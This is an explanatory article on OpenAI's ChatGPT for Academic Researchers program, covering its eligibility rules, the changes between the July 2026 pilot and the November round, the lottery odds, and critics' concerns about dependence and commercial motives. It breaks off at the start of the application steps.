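# OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program: eligibility, rollout and terms

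## What the program is and how it changed between July and November 2026

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is a program in which OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, gives university researchers free use of its paid plans. It began as a pilot on 29 July 2026, and OpenAI enlarged it and changed its terms that November. At the start of December 2026, the program is in its second round, which opened to applications on 23 November. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced 50,000 new grants, available first come, first served. Each grant gives one researcher and up to two collaborators free access to the ChatGPT Plus plan. OpenAI now aims to reach up to 200,000 researchers worldwide through the whole program.

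The free access lasts up to 12 months, according to the program's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering. Participants also get training in using ChatGPT for research. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), describes the program as part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to external research. The same commitment includes NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's work with the Genesis Mission, through which the US Department of Energy is bringing AI to researchers at national laboratories and universities.

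The Rosalind Academic Plan is a newer, separate OpenAI offer with its own application and terms. Applications opened on 15 October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the plan as being for life-science laboratories at US universities. The head of a laboratory applies for everyone in it, and an approved laboratory can receive up to 30 free accounts on ChatGPT Business, a plan for organisations.

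### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of a company's most capable AI models at a given time, so the term covers different products over time. In July, OpenAI's frontier models were the GPT-5.6 family: Sol for the hardest scientific and mathematical problems, Terra for everyday research, and Luna for lighter tasks where speed matters. Pilot participants could also use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. By the end of October, OpenAI had added several successors to ChatGPT, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra. Researchers who join in the November round use whatever models OpenAI offers on the plan at the time, and the list may well change again before the end of the year.

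ChatGPT Plus and the more expensive ChatGPT Pro are OpenAI plans for individuals. Plus has a list price of $20 a month. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, its subscribers can send more messages than users of the free version, choose from more models, upload files for analysis and use deep research, a tool for longer searches through many sources. Pro subscribers get larger allowances. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three versions, at $100, $200 and $500 a month; the $500 version dates from 29 September 2026. Both plans have usage limits, and a subscriber who reaches the limit for one model has to switch to another or wait for the allowance to reset.

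The plans also include different models, and OpenAI uses "Pro" in the names of certain models as well as for the plan. GPT-6 Pro, for example, is a model that runs on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's guide to model limits lists GPT-6 Pro for Pro subscribers and for organisations' plans, while Plus subscribers get Astra in two tools, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

Researchers use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to write and debug code, analyse datasets and build workflows that others can repeat. ChatGPT Work is for longer projects that end in a finished product. Harvard University, which provides ChatGPT to its staff, tells them that ChatGPT Work can plan and carry out research and analysis, work with their files and approved apps, and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. At the launch, OpenAI suggested that scientists could use ChatGPT Work to look for funding, prepare grant applications,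 review literature and draft manuscripts. Pilot participants received both tools along with ordinary ChatGPT.

ChatGPT Edu is the version that a university buys and administers for its own staff and students. Each university decides who gets an account and who pays for it. At Washington University in St. Louis, for instance, WashU IT's *ChatGPT Edu* offers subsidised accounts to some faculty and to students who complete a module on AI literacy, and paid access to other staff and to departments. The university also controls which models its members can use. For researchers whose universities already have Edu, OpenAI said in July that it would coordinate the free program's access through the university's existing workspace.

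A workspace is a shared, administered ChatGPT environment that holds a group's accounts and settings. Once OpenAI has approved researchers who do not go through their university, it emails them a link to set up their own workspace. They can then invite their colleagues.

A seat is one person's free account. A grant is an award to one approved applicant, and it covers seats for the applicant and any colleagues they invite as collaborators. The July target of 100,000 counted people, and OpenAI specified that each collaborator would count toward the total number of accounts. But the November figure of 50,000 is a number of grants. Each grant has three seats, so the round can take in up to 150,000 people, a figure that appears in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026).

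Pilot applicants had to point to a recent paper of their own on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv. These are preprint servers, public sites where researchers post papers before journal review or without it. arXiv began with physics, while bioRxiv serves biology and ChemRxiv serves chemistry.

Participants in the program use OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service, as any other subscriber does. They do not receive the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which would let them run the model on their own computers, inspect it and alter it. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out on launch day that this does not meet a central request of researchers who study AI itself.

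### From the July pilot to the November round

OpenAI announced the program on 29 July, with targets of 10,000 researchers in the summer and 100,000 through 2027. Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris could use it that day. Each approved researcher could invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. OpenAI told Axios that participants would get a year of free access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month Pro account. The program would keep growing through 2027, but this did not extend anyone's free year.

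OpenAI first changed the program on 10 August, within two weeks of the launch. In a note added to the launch announcement, it reported more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats. It would put new applicants on a waitlist while it reviewed the first wave, and fill the initial 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. Those who missed out would remain eligible for later selection, when applications reopened in the autumn. In a letter of 27 August, the University of Oklahoma (2026) told its faculty and postdoctoral researchers about the waitlist and lottery, and described the offer as a free 12-month workspace with up to four invited students or collaborators.

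EconoTimes reported that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by the November announcement. OpenAI doubled the overall target to 200,000 and changed most of the terms for newcomers. New grants provide Plus instead of Pro. An approved researcher can invite two collaborators, down from four in the pilot, but they may now come from a different academic institution. OpenAI also replaced the lottery with grants awarded in the order eligible people apply. It promised to email account activation instructions to qualified researchers on the waitlist before 23 November.

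| | Pilot | November round |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the whole program | 100,000 people through 2027 | Up to 200,000 people |
| Size of the round | 10,000 seats planned for the summer | 50,000 grants, for up to 150,000 people |
| Plan given | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| Seats per grant | Up to five: the researcher and up to four collaborators | Up to three: the researcher and up to two collaborators |
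| Method of selection | Lottery among eligible applicants (announced 10 August) | First come, first served among eligible applicants |
| Opening date | 29 July 2026 | 23 November 2026 (announced 16 November) |

The length of a grant is missing from the table because it hardly changed: a year in the pilot, up to 12 months now.

### Articles that still give the July terms

Anyone who looks up the program will probably find the old terms first. Most of the English-language press covered the launch in July, and those articles remain online unchanged. The Axios article lists 100,000 academics, four collaborators and Pro-level access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) gives the same total and an initial group of 10,000. In Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, Campbell (2026) also described a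 program that would start with 10,000 participants in the summer. These articles were accurate when they were published, but they don't cover what OpenAI offers new applicants in December.

Some coverage also got small details wrong. Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers* says the program will reach that number "by 2027", but OpenAI wrote "through 2027", which allows a year longer. In November, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, correctly reported that the new round would cover up to 150,000 people, but it put the overall total with free access at more than 200,000 researchers, where OpenAI had written "up to 200,000".

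OpenAI's earlier pages add to the confusion. The launch announcement still has its original headline figure of 100,000, with the August note about the lottery above the text. On the company's community forum, OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* invited scientists to apply on the July terms, including the provision for four collaborators. At least one reader replied that they had shared the post with the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and copies shared this way are hard to retract.

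The July terms still apply only to people who received a grant under them. OpenAI states on its help page that earlier awards keep their own terms, so a pilot participant with Pro and four collaborators does not drop to Plus. Grants that OpenAI approves after 16 November come with Plus seats, regardless of when the researcher applied. A researcher who applied in August, was waitlisted and won approval in late November therefore gets the new terms, even though the page on which she applied described the old ones.

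## OpenAI's case for the program and the "catch" its critics see

OpenAI's case for giving away paid accounts begins with unequal access to the best AI. In the July launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that the benefits of frontier AI should not stay with a few companies and well-funded laboratories. A large drug company can buy top-tier accounts for its whole research staff, while a postdoctoral researcher at a small university may be using the free version of ChatGPT. If AI speeds up research as much as OpenAI expects, this gap will soon affect who makes discoveries, and good ideas will go untested because the people who had them couldn't afford the tools.

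OpenAI connects the program to its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In a November post, *Our new blog for science*, the company wrote that speeding up scientific discovery is among the most effective ways to pursue that mission.

OpenAI also described its strategy as supplying capable tools and letting researchers pursue the questions they know best. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the best approach was to "empower scientists, not to try to figure out everything ourselves", according to the Indian magazine Outlook Business. The Next Web's *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on "more shots on goal against humanity's hardest problems". Dividing the work this way makes sense because specialists know which questions in their field are worth asking, which data they can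 trust and which approaches have already failed, and no company could hire enough of them to cover every field.

OpenAI's examples fit this description. The physicist Rogerio Jorge and his team use AI to develop open-source software for designing fusion devices. The computer scientists Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye worked out a proof with the help of GPT-5.5 Pro about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems in many dimensions, then checked and refined it themselves. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes other examples from an OpenAI video. Stirling Churchman, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, gave a model a scientific paper and had histograms for practically every tissue within about ten minutes. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at UC Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, argued that the number of people working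 on a problem has traditionally limited the number of imaginative leaps, and that AI agents could greatly raise that limit. Since OpenAI picked all of these cases, they are better evidence of what skilled users can do with the tools than of what an average participant will get from them.

OpenAI also said that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in July. Among researchers in the same field, it reported, the heaviest fifth of AI users devoted nearly 7% of their requests to tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for the rest. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the heaviest users take on more ambitious work. They may, but this doesn't show that giving people more AI makes them more ambitious, since scientists with big projects already have more reason to use AI heavily.

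OpenAI's own results in mathematics soon complicated the idea that it would leave the problems to researchers. On 8 September, six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". The agents ran on a model that was not then publicly available. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics.

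In July OpenAI said that its strategy was neither to decide which scientific problems deserve attention nor to try to solve them all itself. Solving some of them is consistent with the second part, but taking on famous open problems is harder to reconcile with the first. A mathematician with a free account could reasonably feel that the division of labour had changed, because the company had worked on well-known problems in her field with a system she couldn't use. OpenAI answers that such progress makes sharing more urgent. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents proofs its system generated, calls widespread access fundamental to supporting scientists and mathematicians as they define the future of their disciplines. This is probably the best argument for the program, because if AI is going to change a field anyway, the people in it are better off with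 the tools.

### What the $250 million covers

Up to a fifth of the more than $250 million OpenAI has committed to outside science was public almost 17 months before the free accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI*, published on 4 March 2025, announced $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its API, which lets researchers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE incorrectly dated this money to "last May".

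NextGenAI supports 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Boston Public Library, and it covers a wider range of work than free accounts do. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital use the funds and tools to shorten the wait for a diagnosis, especially of rare diseases. Oxford's Bodleian Library is digitising rare texts and using the API to transcribe them. At MIT, students and staff can use the funding to train and adapt their own AI models, which they cannot do with a ChatGPT account.

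The commitment's other named part is OpenAI's support for the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. A week before the launch of the academic program, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) set out what the company would provide:

- $4 million in access to Codex for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities, or roughly $2,000 each
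- $3 million in API support for two large scientific campaigns
- up to $10 million of API usage for which participating researchers pay $2.5 million
- early or special access to certain models for selected staff at the national laboratories.

One of the two campaigns will look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other will map where AI can already make scientific advances from existing knowledge and data, and where researchers still need new evidence from the physical world. As in the academic program, OpenAI's principle is that researchers should define the questions, choose the methods and check the results.

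The dollar amounts in the Genesis list are all for OpenAI's own products and total $14.5 million, counting the API discount at its full $7.5 million. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the academic program when it launched. At list price, a year of ChatGPT Pro for the original 100,000 people would cost $240 million, nearly all of the $250 million commitment, while a year of Plus for everyone the November round can take would cost $36 million. These sums don't measure what the accounts cost OpenAI to run, but they suggest that the $250 million is partly the list price of OpenAI's services, and that universities should not think of it as a research fund of that size.

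OpenAI's later contribution to mathematicians will instead help fund those who evaluate research that AI has produced, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The money is part of initiatives that the Simons Foundation (2026), a private American funder of mathematics and science, announced on 15 October to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI. The foundation, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic will put in $15 million in money and resources, of which OpenAI pledged $5 million.

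They have plenty to evaluate, since OpenAI's online collection of mathematical results held 719 manuscripts in mid-October, after three withdrawals. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the pledge to mathematicians' anger at the company. The money still meets a need that free accounts don't, because a specialist needs time to read a proof and work out what it means for the field.

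### The three worries in Srugim's article

The word "catch" comes from a Hebrew article by Avishai Levy on the Israeli news site Srugim, *OpenAI מחלקת מנוי חינם לעשרות אלפים*, published on 1 August 2026, three days after the launch. The full headline translates roughly as "OpenAI is handing out free subscriptions to tens of thousands, but there's a catch". In the subheading, Levy raised worries about dependence, control of knowledge, and limited access to the models themselves.

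The three worries are questions about the arrangement, rather than the hidden charge or unpleasant clause that the headline alone might suggest. A researcher could find nothing objectionable in the terms of her grant and still wonder whether her laboratory should rely on one company for so much of its work.

In the week of the launch, The Next Web described the worry about dependence in more detail. It reported that sceptics saw a "flywheel", a process in which each turn makes the next one easier. In their view, OpenAI gets researchers used to a limited allowance of computing power, learns from how they use it, and keeps its greatest computing power for itself. If a generation of scientists learns to think with ChatGPT, competitors will struggle to win them over. The Next Web did not name the sceptics. Their argument was a prediction based on OpenAI's incentives, since no participant had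 yet held an account for more than a few days.

The prediction is still plausible. A research group that uses ChatGPT every day builds up saved instructions, connections to its data and reference managers, and shared habits. None of this legally ties the group to OpenAI, but rebuilding it around another company's product would take time. New students will also tend to learn whichever tool the group already uses. The models remain OpenAI's, but The Next Web pointed out that the software directing them in Codex and ChatGPT Work is open source, so outside programmers can study and adapt it.

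"Control of knowledge" is vaguer and can cover two concerns. The first is what a company might learn from unpublished ideas and data that researchers type into its product. OpenAI has partly addressed this by promising not to train its models on participants' data by default. That promise doesn't address the second concern, which is what happens when much of the expertise in a field passes through one commercial service whose owner decides which models to offer, what they will refuse to do and when to replace them.

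The last worry is limited access to the models. Some scientists who study AI want the model weights, which OpenAI is not offering. The Navier–Stokes result drew attention to another limit, because OpenAI had used a model that was not yet available by subscription. Participants can use the best models on their plan, but these may be some way behind OpenAI's best.

### What OpenAI stands to gain

Some of the business press saw the program as a way to find customers. SiliconANGLE suggested that once a few researchers in a university department start using ChatGPT, colleagues without free seats might follow by buying subscriptions or writing software that uses OpenAI's paid API. Outlook Business expected the program to encourage wider adoption in universities and research organisations, and to help OpenAI build long-term relationships with scientists.

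Universities themselves might become customers, though neither outlet went as far as predicting it. OpenAI has sold them ChatGPT Edu since May 2024. A university with dozens of researchers on free accounts already has people who know the product, can vouch for it and will want to keep it after their year is up. It may also prefer one contract that its IT department manages to many separate workspaces. Software companies have long given students and academics free or cheap licences for similar reasons, and many researchers have done good work with them.

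Falling costs also let OpenAI be more generous. The Next Web connected the program with an OpenAI announcement from the same week about cheaper AI agents. GPT-5.6 had used Codex to rewrite some of the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models, and the company reported that this made them over 15% more efficient. The Next Web concluded that the free accounts and the savings were parts of one strategy, in which cheaper computing lets OpenAI give more away and the free accounts draw more people into its products. OpenAI has not described the program this way, but the explanation fits its decision in November to offer a cheaper plan to more people.

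OpenAI openly says what it gets in return. At the launch, it wrote that it would use participants' feedback to learn what its models do well and badly in research, and how to improve them for scientists. In November, it added that comments on uses, capabilities and support would shape future rounds, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI has collected structured feedback like this before, at an event with nine national laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried its models on problems from their own fields. Feedback of this quality would be expensive to buy, because few people can spot a model's subtle mistakes about gene regulation or plasma physics.

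These criticisms don't refute OpenAI's case. A company can hope for future customers and still give researchers something they need, and participants may be glad to get better models in return for their comments. The commercial motive matters more for the program's future. OpenAI has already moved new participants to a cheaper plan, and it could change the program again if it stopped being worth the cost.

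### Four questions on which the sides part

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how open the program is. OpenAI points to the number of people it reaches, a target that doubled to 200,000 in November. Critics who want to inspect the models care about what participants can do with them, which the higher target did not change. Even 200,000 places are few compared with the 1.3 million people who were already using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, although many of them would not qualify as academic researchers.

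Another question is whether a free year creates dependence. The answer depends on how many researchers pay, move to a competitor or go without when their access ends. The first participants received their accounts at the end of July 2026, so their free year runs until the summer of 2027. Until then, the best indicators are the price of staying and how easily a group can move its work elsewhere.

The sides also differ on who controls the data and the models. OpenAI emphasises its promise about training and privacy and security protections like those it gives business customers. But the company may study how participants use ChatGPT, and it alone decides when to change or retire a model. A chemist satisfied with the privacy terms might still have trouble repeating an analysis a year later if the model she used is no longer available.

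Finally, they disagree about whether access improves research. R&D World collected evidence for both sides. Google reported that its AI Co-Scientist took two days to reach a hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. An AI system from the research non-profit FutureHouse proposed a glaucoma drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of sight loss, and human researchers ran the lab experiments. But a January editorial in *Science* warned that AI could make the scientific literature less reliable, and arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for submissions with invented references or other clear signs that nobody checked the AI's output.

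R&D World also described a July experiment in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write research papers. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and found that the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working. The Navier–Stokes result followed within six weeks, so the July scores are a poor guide to the most AI can now do.

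They are also an indirect guide to the program, because its participants direct the work themselves. The closest evidence so far is OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 pilot users. In its survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those expectations don't show that AI improves research, since a scientist could finish a paper in half the time without making it any better.

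## Who can apply

An applicant in the November round must meet six conditions, which OpenAI sets out on the program's help page. She must be a research faculty member or a postdoctoral researcher. She must belong to an eligible academic institution, and it must be in a supported country. Her field must be on OpenAI's list, she must have published research related to it in the past three years, and she must plan to use ChatGPT for academic research. The eligible fields are:

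- biological sciences
- chemistry and materials
- computer science
- earth and planetary sciences
- engineering
- mathematics
- physics

OpenAI states on the same page that meeting these criteria does not guarantee approval. It doesn't explain there why it might refuse someone who meets them.

"Research faculty" is slightly ambiguous, because some American universities use the term for a separate class of research staff who teach little or not at all. OpenAI probably means any faculty member who does research. In its August letter about the pilot, the University of Oklahoma (2026) wrote "faculty and postdoctoral researchers". So a professor with a heavy teaching load should qualify if she also publishes. It is less clear whether staff scientists and research software engineers qualify. Many do research full time, but their universities may not count them as faculty, and OpenAI doesn't mention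 them.

### How the conditions have changed since July

In its July launch announcement, OpenAI required institutions to be "recognized, degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity". On the current help page, it asks only for "an eligible academic institution" and does not define the term. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule or only shortened the description, so it is unclear whether a college that was ineligible in July would qualify now.

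Even the July wording was vague. "High level of research activity" resembles a label that the Carnegie Classification, a standard grouping of American colleges, long used for its second tier of research universities. But OpenAI's announcement cited no such standard, and an American classification would not help in judging universities in France or Japan.

The list of eligible fields has become clearer since launch, when Axios gave biology, chemistry, computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics as examples. Those examples did not include Earth and planetary sciences, so a geologist could have concluded from the article that she was ineligible. Computer science has been on the list throughout, so AI researchers can apply, though a free account won't give them the model weights that many of them want.

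The publication requirement has changed since launch. OpenAI's launch announcement asked applicants for information about their active research. According to the University of Oklahoma's letter, applicants had to provide a paper on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv from the past three years that named them as an author, and briefly describe how they would use ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page now requires published research from the past three years and doesn't name any preprint servers.

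The help page is a better guide to the November round than the Oklahoma letter, because OpenAI has updated the page with the November terms, while the letter describes the pilot. A journal article should now be enough, even if its author has never posted a preprint. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a preprint alone still counts as "published". Rejecting one would be odd, since OpenAI asked for preprints in the summer, but an applicant who has both would be safer citing the journal article.

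This matters because preprint habits differ widely between fields. Mathematicians and physicists routinely post their papers on arXiv. Many engineers publish only in journals and conference proceedings, and some earth scientists use a separate server, EarthArXiv. Under the pilot's rule, a civil engineer with ten recent journal articles and no preprint could not apply, while a mathematician with one short note on arXiv could. One advantage of the rule was that anyone can check a preprint's author and date for free. Researchers who gave up in August because they had no preprint have good reason to try again.

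### The two institutions OpenAI named first

The École normale supérieure, one of the two institutions that had access on launch day, clearly fits the July wording because it teaches students, awards degrees and has a long record of research, especially in mathematics.

OpenAI named the Institute for Advanced Study as one of its first institutions, although the Institute does not meet a condition in the same announcement. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Institute for Advanced Study*, states that it has no degree programmes. Shen (2015), in *Is the Institute for Advanced Study Part of Princeton University?*, explained that it has no students, formal curriculum or scheduled courses. The Institute is separate from Princeton University, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a private, independent academic institution, with about 30 permanent faculty and some 200 visiting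 scholars a year.

The most likely explanation is that the Institute joined through a different route. According to OpenAI's help page, researchers can set up their own workspace after approval, or OpenAI can arrange access with an institution, which then assigns the seats. If OpenAI dealt directly with the Institute, it may have applied the rule about degrees only to people who applied on their own. This is a guess, because the launch announcement doesn't explain the mismatch.

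Whatever the reason, including the Institute is easy to defend on academic grounds. By the Institute's own count, 46 of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have worked there. The current phrase "academic institution" also describes it better than "degree-granting" did. Scientists at other research institutes that award no degrees, such as those of Germany's Max Planck Society, can cite this precedent but can't rely on it, because OpenAI has published no general exception.

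Not everyone at the Institute meets the other conditions either. Two of its four Schools, Historical Studies and Social Science, are outside the eligible fields. Its visiting scholars range from new postdoctoral researchers to senior professors on sabbatical, according to the Institute for Advanced Study, and some stay for only one term. A short visit could cause a problem because approved applicants must sign in with the exact institutional email address on their application. A visitor whose Institute address will expire in the spring would do better to apply through their home university, if it is eligible.

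### What collaborators must show

An approved researcher can now invite up to two collaborators, who face lighter conditions. In the pilot, collaborators had to come from the researcher's institution and verify their affiliation. The University of Oklahoma told its staff that students could join as collaborators but could not apply independently. Applicants there had to confirm their affiliation through SheerID, a company that checks eligibility for offers limited to groups such as students and teachers.

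Since November, collaborators may come from the researcher's own institution or another academic one. The researcher invites each collaborator at their academic email address, and the collaborator must sign in to ChatGPT with that address before opening the invitation. OpenAI's help page refers to "eligible collaborators" but gives no separate rules about their post, field or publications, so an academic affiliation appears to be enough. OpenAI could still decide that someone is ineligible, so it would be safer to ask first before inviting a colleague from an unlisted field.

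Opening the grants to people at other institutions makes the program more useful to the many scientists who collaborate outside their own. Under the July terms, researchers could give their free seats only to people at their own university, even if most of their collaborators worked elsewhere.

### Who is left out

Some people who can't apply can still get a seat through someone else's grant. The table shows how the current conditions apply to the main groups.

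| Group | Can they apply? | Can they join as collaborators? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | No | Yes, if an approved researcher invites them |
| Humanities and social science scholars | No, unless their research also belongs to an eligible field | Probably, since OpenAI gives no field rule for collaborators |
| Clinical researchers | Only if their research belongs to an eligible field | Probably |
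| Staff at teaching colleges | Unclear | Probably, including on a grant held elsewhere |
| Independent scholars | No | No, unless they have an academic affiliation and email address |
| Researchers in unsupported countries | No | Unlikely |

The rule about posts disadvantages doctoral students most. They often write a laboratory's code and run its analyses, so they would use the tools as much as anyone, but they need an invitation from a supervisor or another approved researcher. A professor with six students has to choose which of them to invite. The separate Rosalind Academic Plan is another possible option for students in life-science laboratories at US universities.

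For researchers in the humanities and social sciences, eligibility depends partly on how OpenAI judges their field. A linguist who builds language models could reasonably apply as a computer scientist, since the publication condition concerns the subject of her research and OpenAI doesn't mention departments. An economist has a weaker case. Some economists had the right kind of preprint in the summer, because arXiv has an economics section, but they worked in the wrong field, and the new publication rule doesn't help them.

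Some of these scholars could use a different OpenAI offer. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its effects on society and ways of reducing its risks. Nonprofits and researchers at academic institutions and other research organisations can apply. A sociologist studying how employers use AI in hiring would have a good case, but a medieval historian who wants help with Latin charters would not. API credits are also less convenient than a ChatGPT account for someone who doesn't program.

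Many clinical researchers publish only in medical journals or post preprints on medRxiv, a health sciences server that was not among the three in the Oklahoma letter, so they could have failed the pilot's publication rule. That rule no longer applies, but the list of eligible fields still does not include medicine. A cancer geneticist can apply under biological sciences, but a surgeon comparing recovery times after two operations would have more trouble. Clinical researchers who get in may find the workspace of limited use for clinical work, since the University of Oklahoma told its researchers not to put protected health information, such as identifiable patient records, into it.

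Teaching colleges did not meet the July condition on research activity, and whether they qualify now depends on how OpenAI defines an eligible institution. A chemist at such a college who publishes regularly has little to lose by applying. She may also know someone at a research university who could give her a spare seat, which the July terms did not allow.

Independent scholars without an email address from an academic institution can't join, even as collaborators. This rules out a self-employed mathematician with excellent recent papers, and a scientist at a company unless she also holds an academic post. A retired professor who keeps her university address might be able to join as a collaborator.

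The country condition refers to "supported countries", which OpenAI generally uses to mean the places where it offers its services, though the help page doesn't list them. A strong publication record doesn't help an applicant whose university is in an unsupported country. A grant holder in a supported country could try to invite the applicant, who would still have to sign in to ChatGPT from a country where OpenAI doesn't offer it.

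### How well the conditions fit OpenAI's aim

Some of the conditions serve OpenAI's stated aim at launch of spreading the best AI beyond rich companies and laboratories. Postdoctoral researchers, who rarely control a budget, can apply on their own. The requirement of one relevant publication in three years is easy for an active scientist to meet, and the November changes removed the preprint requirement and the limit on where collaborators work.

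OpenAI doesn't ask applicants how much money they have, so a professor whose laboratory could easily pay for ChatGPT is as eligible as one whose department has no software budget. The July condition on research activity also favoured universities that already attract research money, and the first two institutions OpenAI named are among the most prestigious in the world. The Institute for Advanced Study isn't a typical example of a place that lacks resources. It had an operating budget of $64 million in 2020–21 for a few hundred scholars, with no laboratories to run. But that money pays for stipends, housing and libraries, so a postdoctoral researcher there may not be able to afford a Pro account.

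OpenAI has practical reasons for leaving need out of the conditions. It can check an email address and a publication quickly, but to find out which laboratories are short of money it would have to examine their budgets, and applicants would have an incentive to understate their funds. A rule based on institutions would be simpler than a test of need. For example, OpenAI could explicitly admit teaching colleges whose staff publish, or accept applications from doctoral students whose supervisors have no grant.

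Allowing collaborators from other institutions is probably the most useful step so far for researchers at poorer universities, but access depends on personal connections. A physicist at a small college who trained locally and has never worked abroad may not know anyone with a seat to offer, while a colleague who trained at a leading university may know several. The pilot had participants in 33 countries, well beyond the United States and France, but the number of countries doesn't show how many participants work at universities that could have bought the accounts themselves.

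## How places are allotted

OpenAI limits the number of places in each round, so researchers who meet the conditions may not get one. Applying early improves their chances in the current round, but it made no difference in the pilot, when OpenAI allotted places by draw.

### Applying in the pilot

Applications opened on 29 July with no mention of a lottery. Applicants had to confirm their affiliation, point to a recent paper and briefly describe their plans. Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor the University of Oklahoma's letter mentioned a budget, references or a full research proposal, so most people could probably finish the application in one sitting.

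Applying is easy, and by 10 August, 12 days after the launch, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications. At five seats each, these came to more than 65,000 seats, but OpenAI had planned only 10,000 for the summer.

The 65,000 figure is a maximum, and the actual number of people was probably smaller. Some applicants would have worked alone or invited only one student. Others were probably colleagues who applied separately and meant to invite each other, in which case the calculation counts them more than once. But even without the people they invited, the 13,000 applicants outnumbered the 10,000 seats.

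OpenAI responded with the waitlist and the lottery. The wording of its note suggests that people waitlisted because they applied after 10 August were not in the first draw, though OpenAI didn't say so outright.

Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure got access without the lottery. They already had it on launch day, before OpenAI had announced any draw. OpenAI mentioned them in the same sentence as its plan to start with 10,000 researchers, so their accounts may have counted toward that number, leaving slightly fewer places for everyone else.

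Collaborators also counted toward the program's total, so a professor who filled all her seats took up as many of the summer's places as five professors working alone.

### The odds in the lottery

An applicant's chance of winning a grant depended on how many seats each winner took. With *N* eligible applicants and an average of *s* seats per winner, there were 10,000 / *s* grants, so the chance of getting one was 10,000 / (*s* × *N*), capped at 100%.

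OpenAI has not published the number of eligible applicants, so any figure for the odds is illustrative. The table uses two values of *N*, one if all 13,000 applicants were eligible and one if 3,000 of them were not.

| Seats per winner | Grants available | Chance with 13,000 eligible applicants | Chance with 10,000 eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 77% | 100% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 38% | 50% |
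| 3 | about 3,300 | 26% | 33% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 15% | 20% |

The bottom row is probably closest to what OpenAI had in mind in August, because OpenAI counted five seats per application when it described the demand. If it also reserved five seats per winner, there were only 2,000 grants in the first draw, whether or not the winners used all their seats.

The lottery ignored connections when it picked names, but colleagues could improve on these odds by agreeing to share a win. If five eligible professors in one department each had a 15% chance and agreed that any winner would invite the other four, each had about a 57% chance of getting a place. A postdoctoral researcher with no eligible colleagues to make such an agreement with had only a 15% chance.

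The program then grew beyond the first 10,000 seats. EconoTimes reported that 20,000 researchers had joined by mid-November. The additional places may have come from further draws, arrangements with universities or both. If all 20,000 had come from the first wave in full groups of five, there would have been 4,000 grants and about a 31% chance of getting one, which is higher than one would have estimated from the August announcement alone.

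### Applying in the November round

OpenAI gave a week's notice of the new round. It had promised early emails to eligible people already on the waitlist, so they would not have to compete with new applicants on the first day. This seems fair to people who had been waiting since August. It is unclear whether grants to people on the waitlist come out of the 50,000 or are additional to them.

For a new applicant who sets up her own workspace, the help page from OpenAI describes roughly this procedure:

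1. She applies through the program page and waits for a decision.
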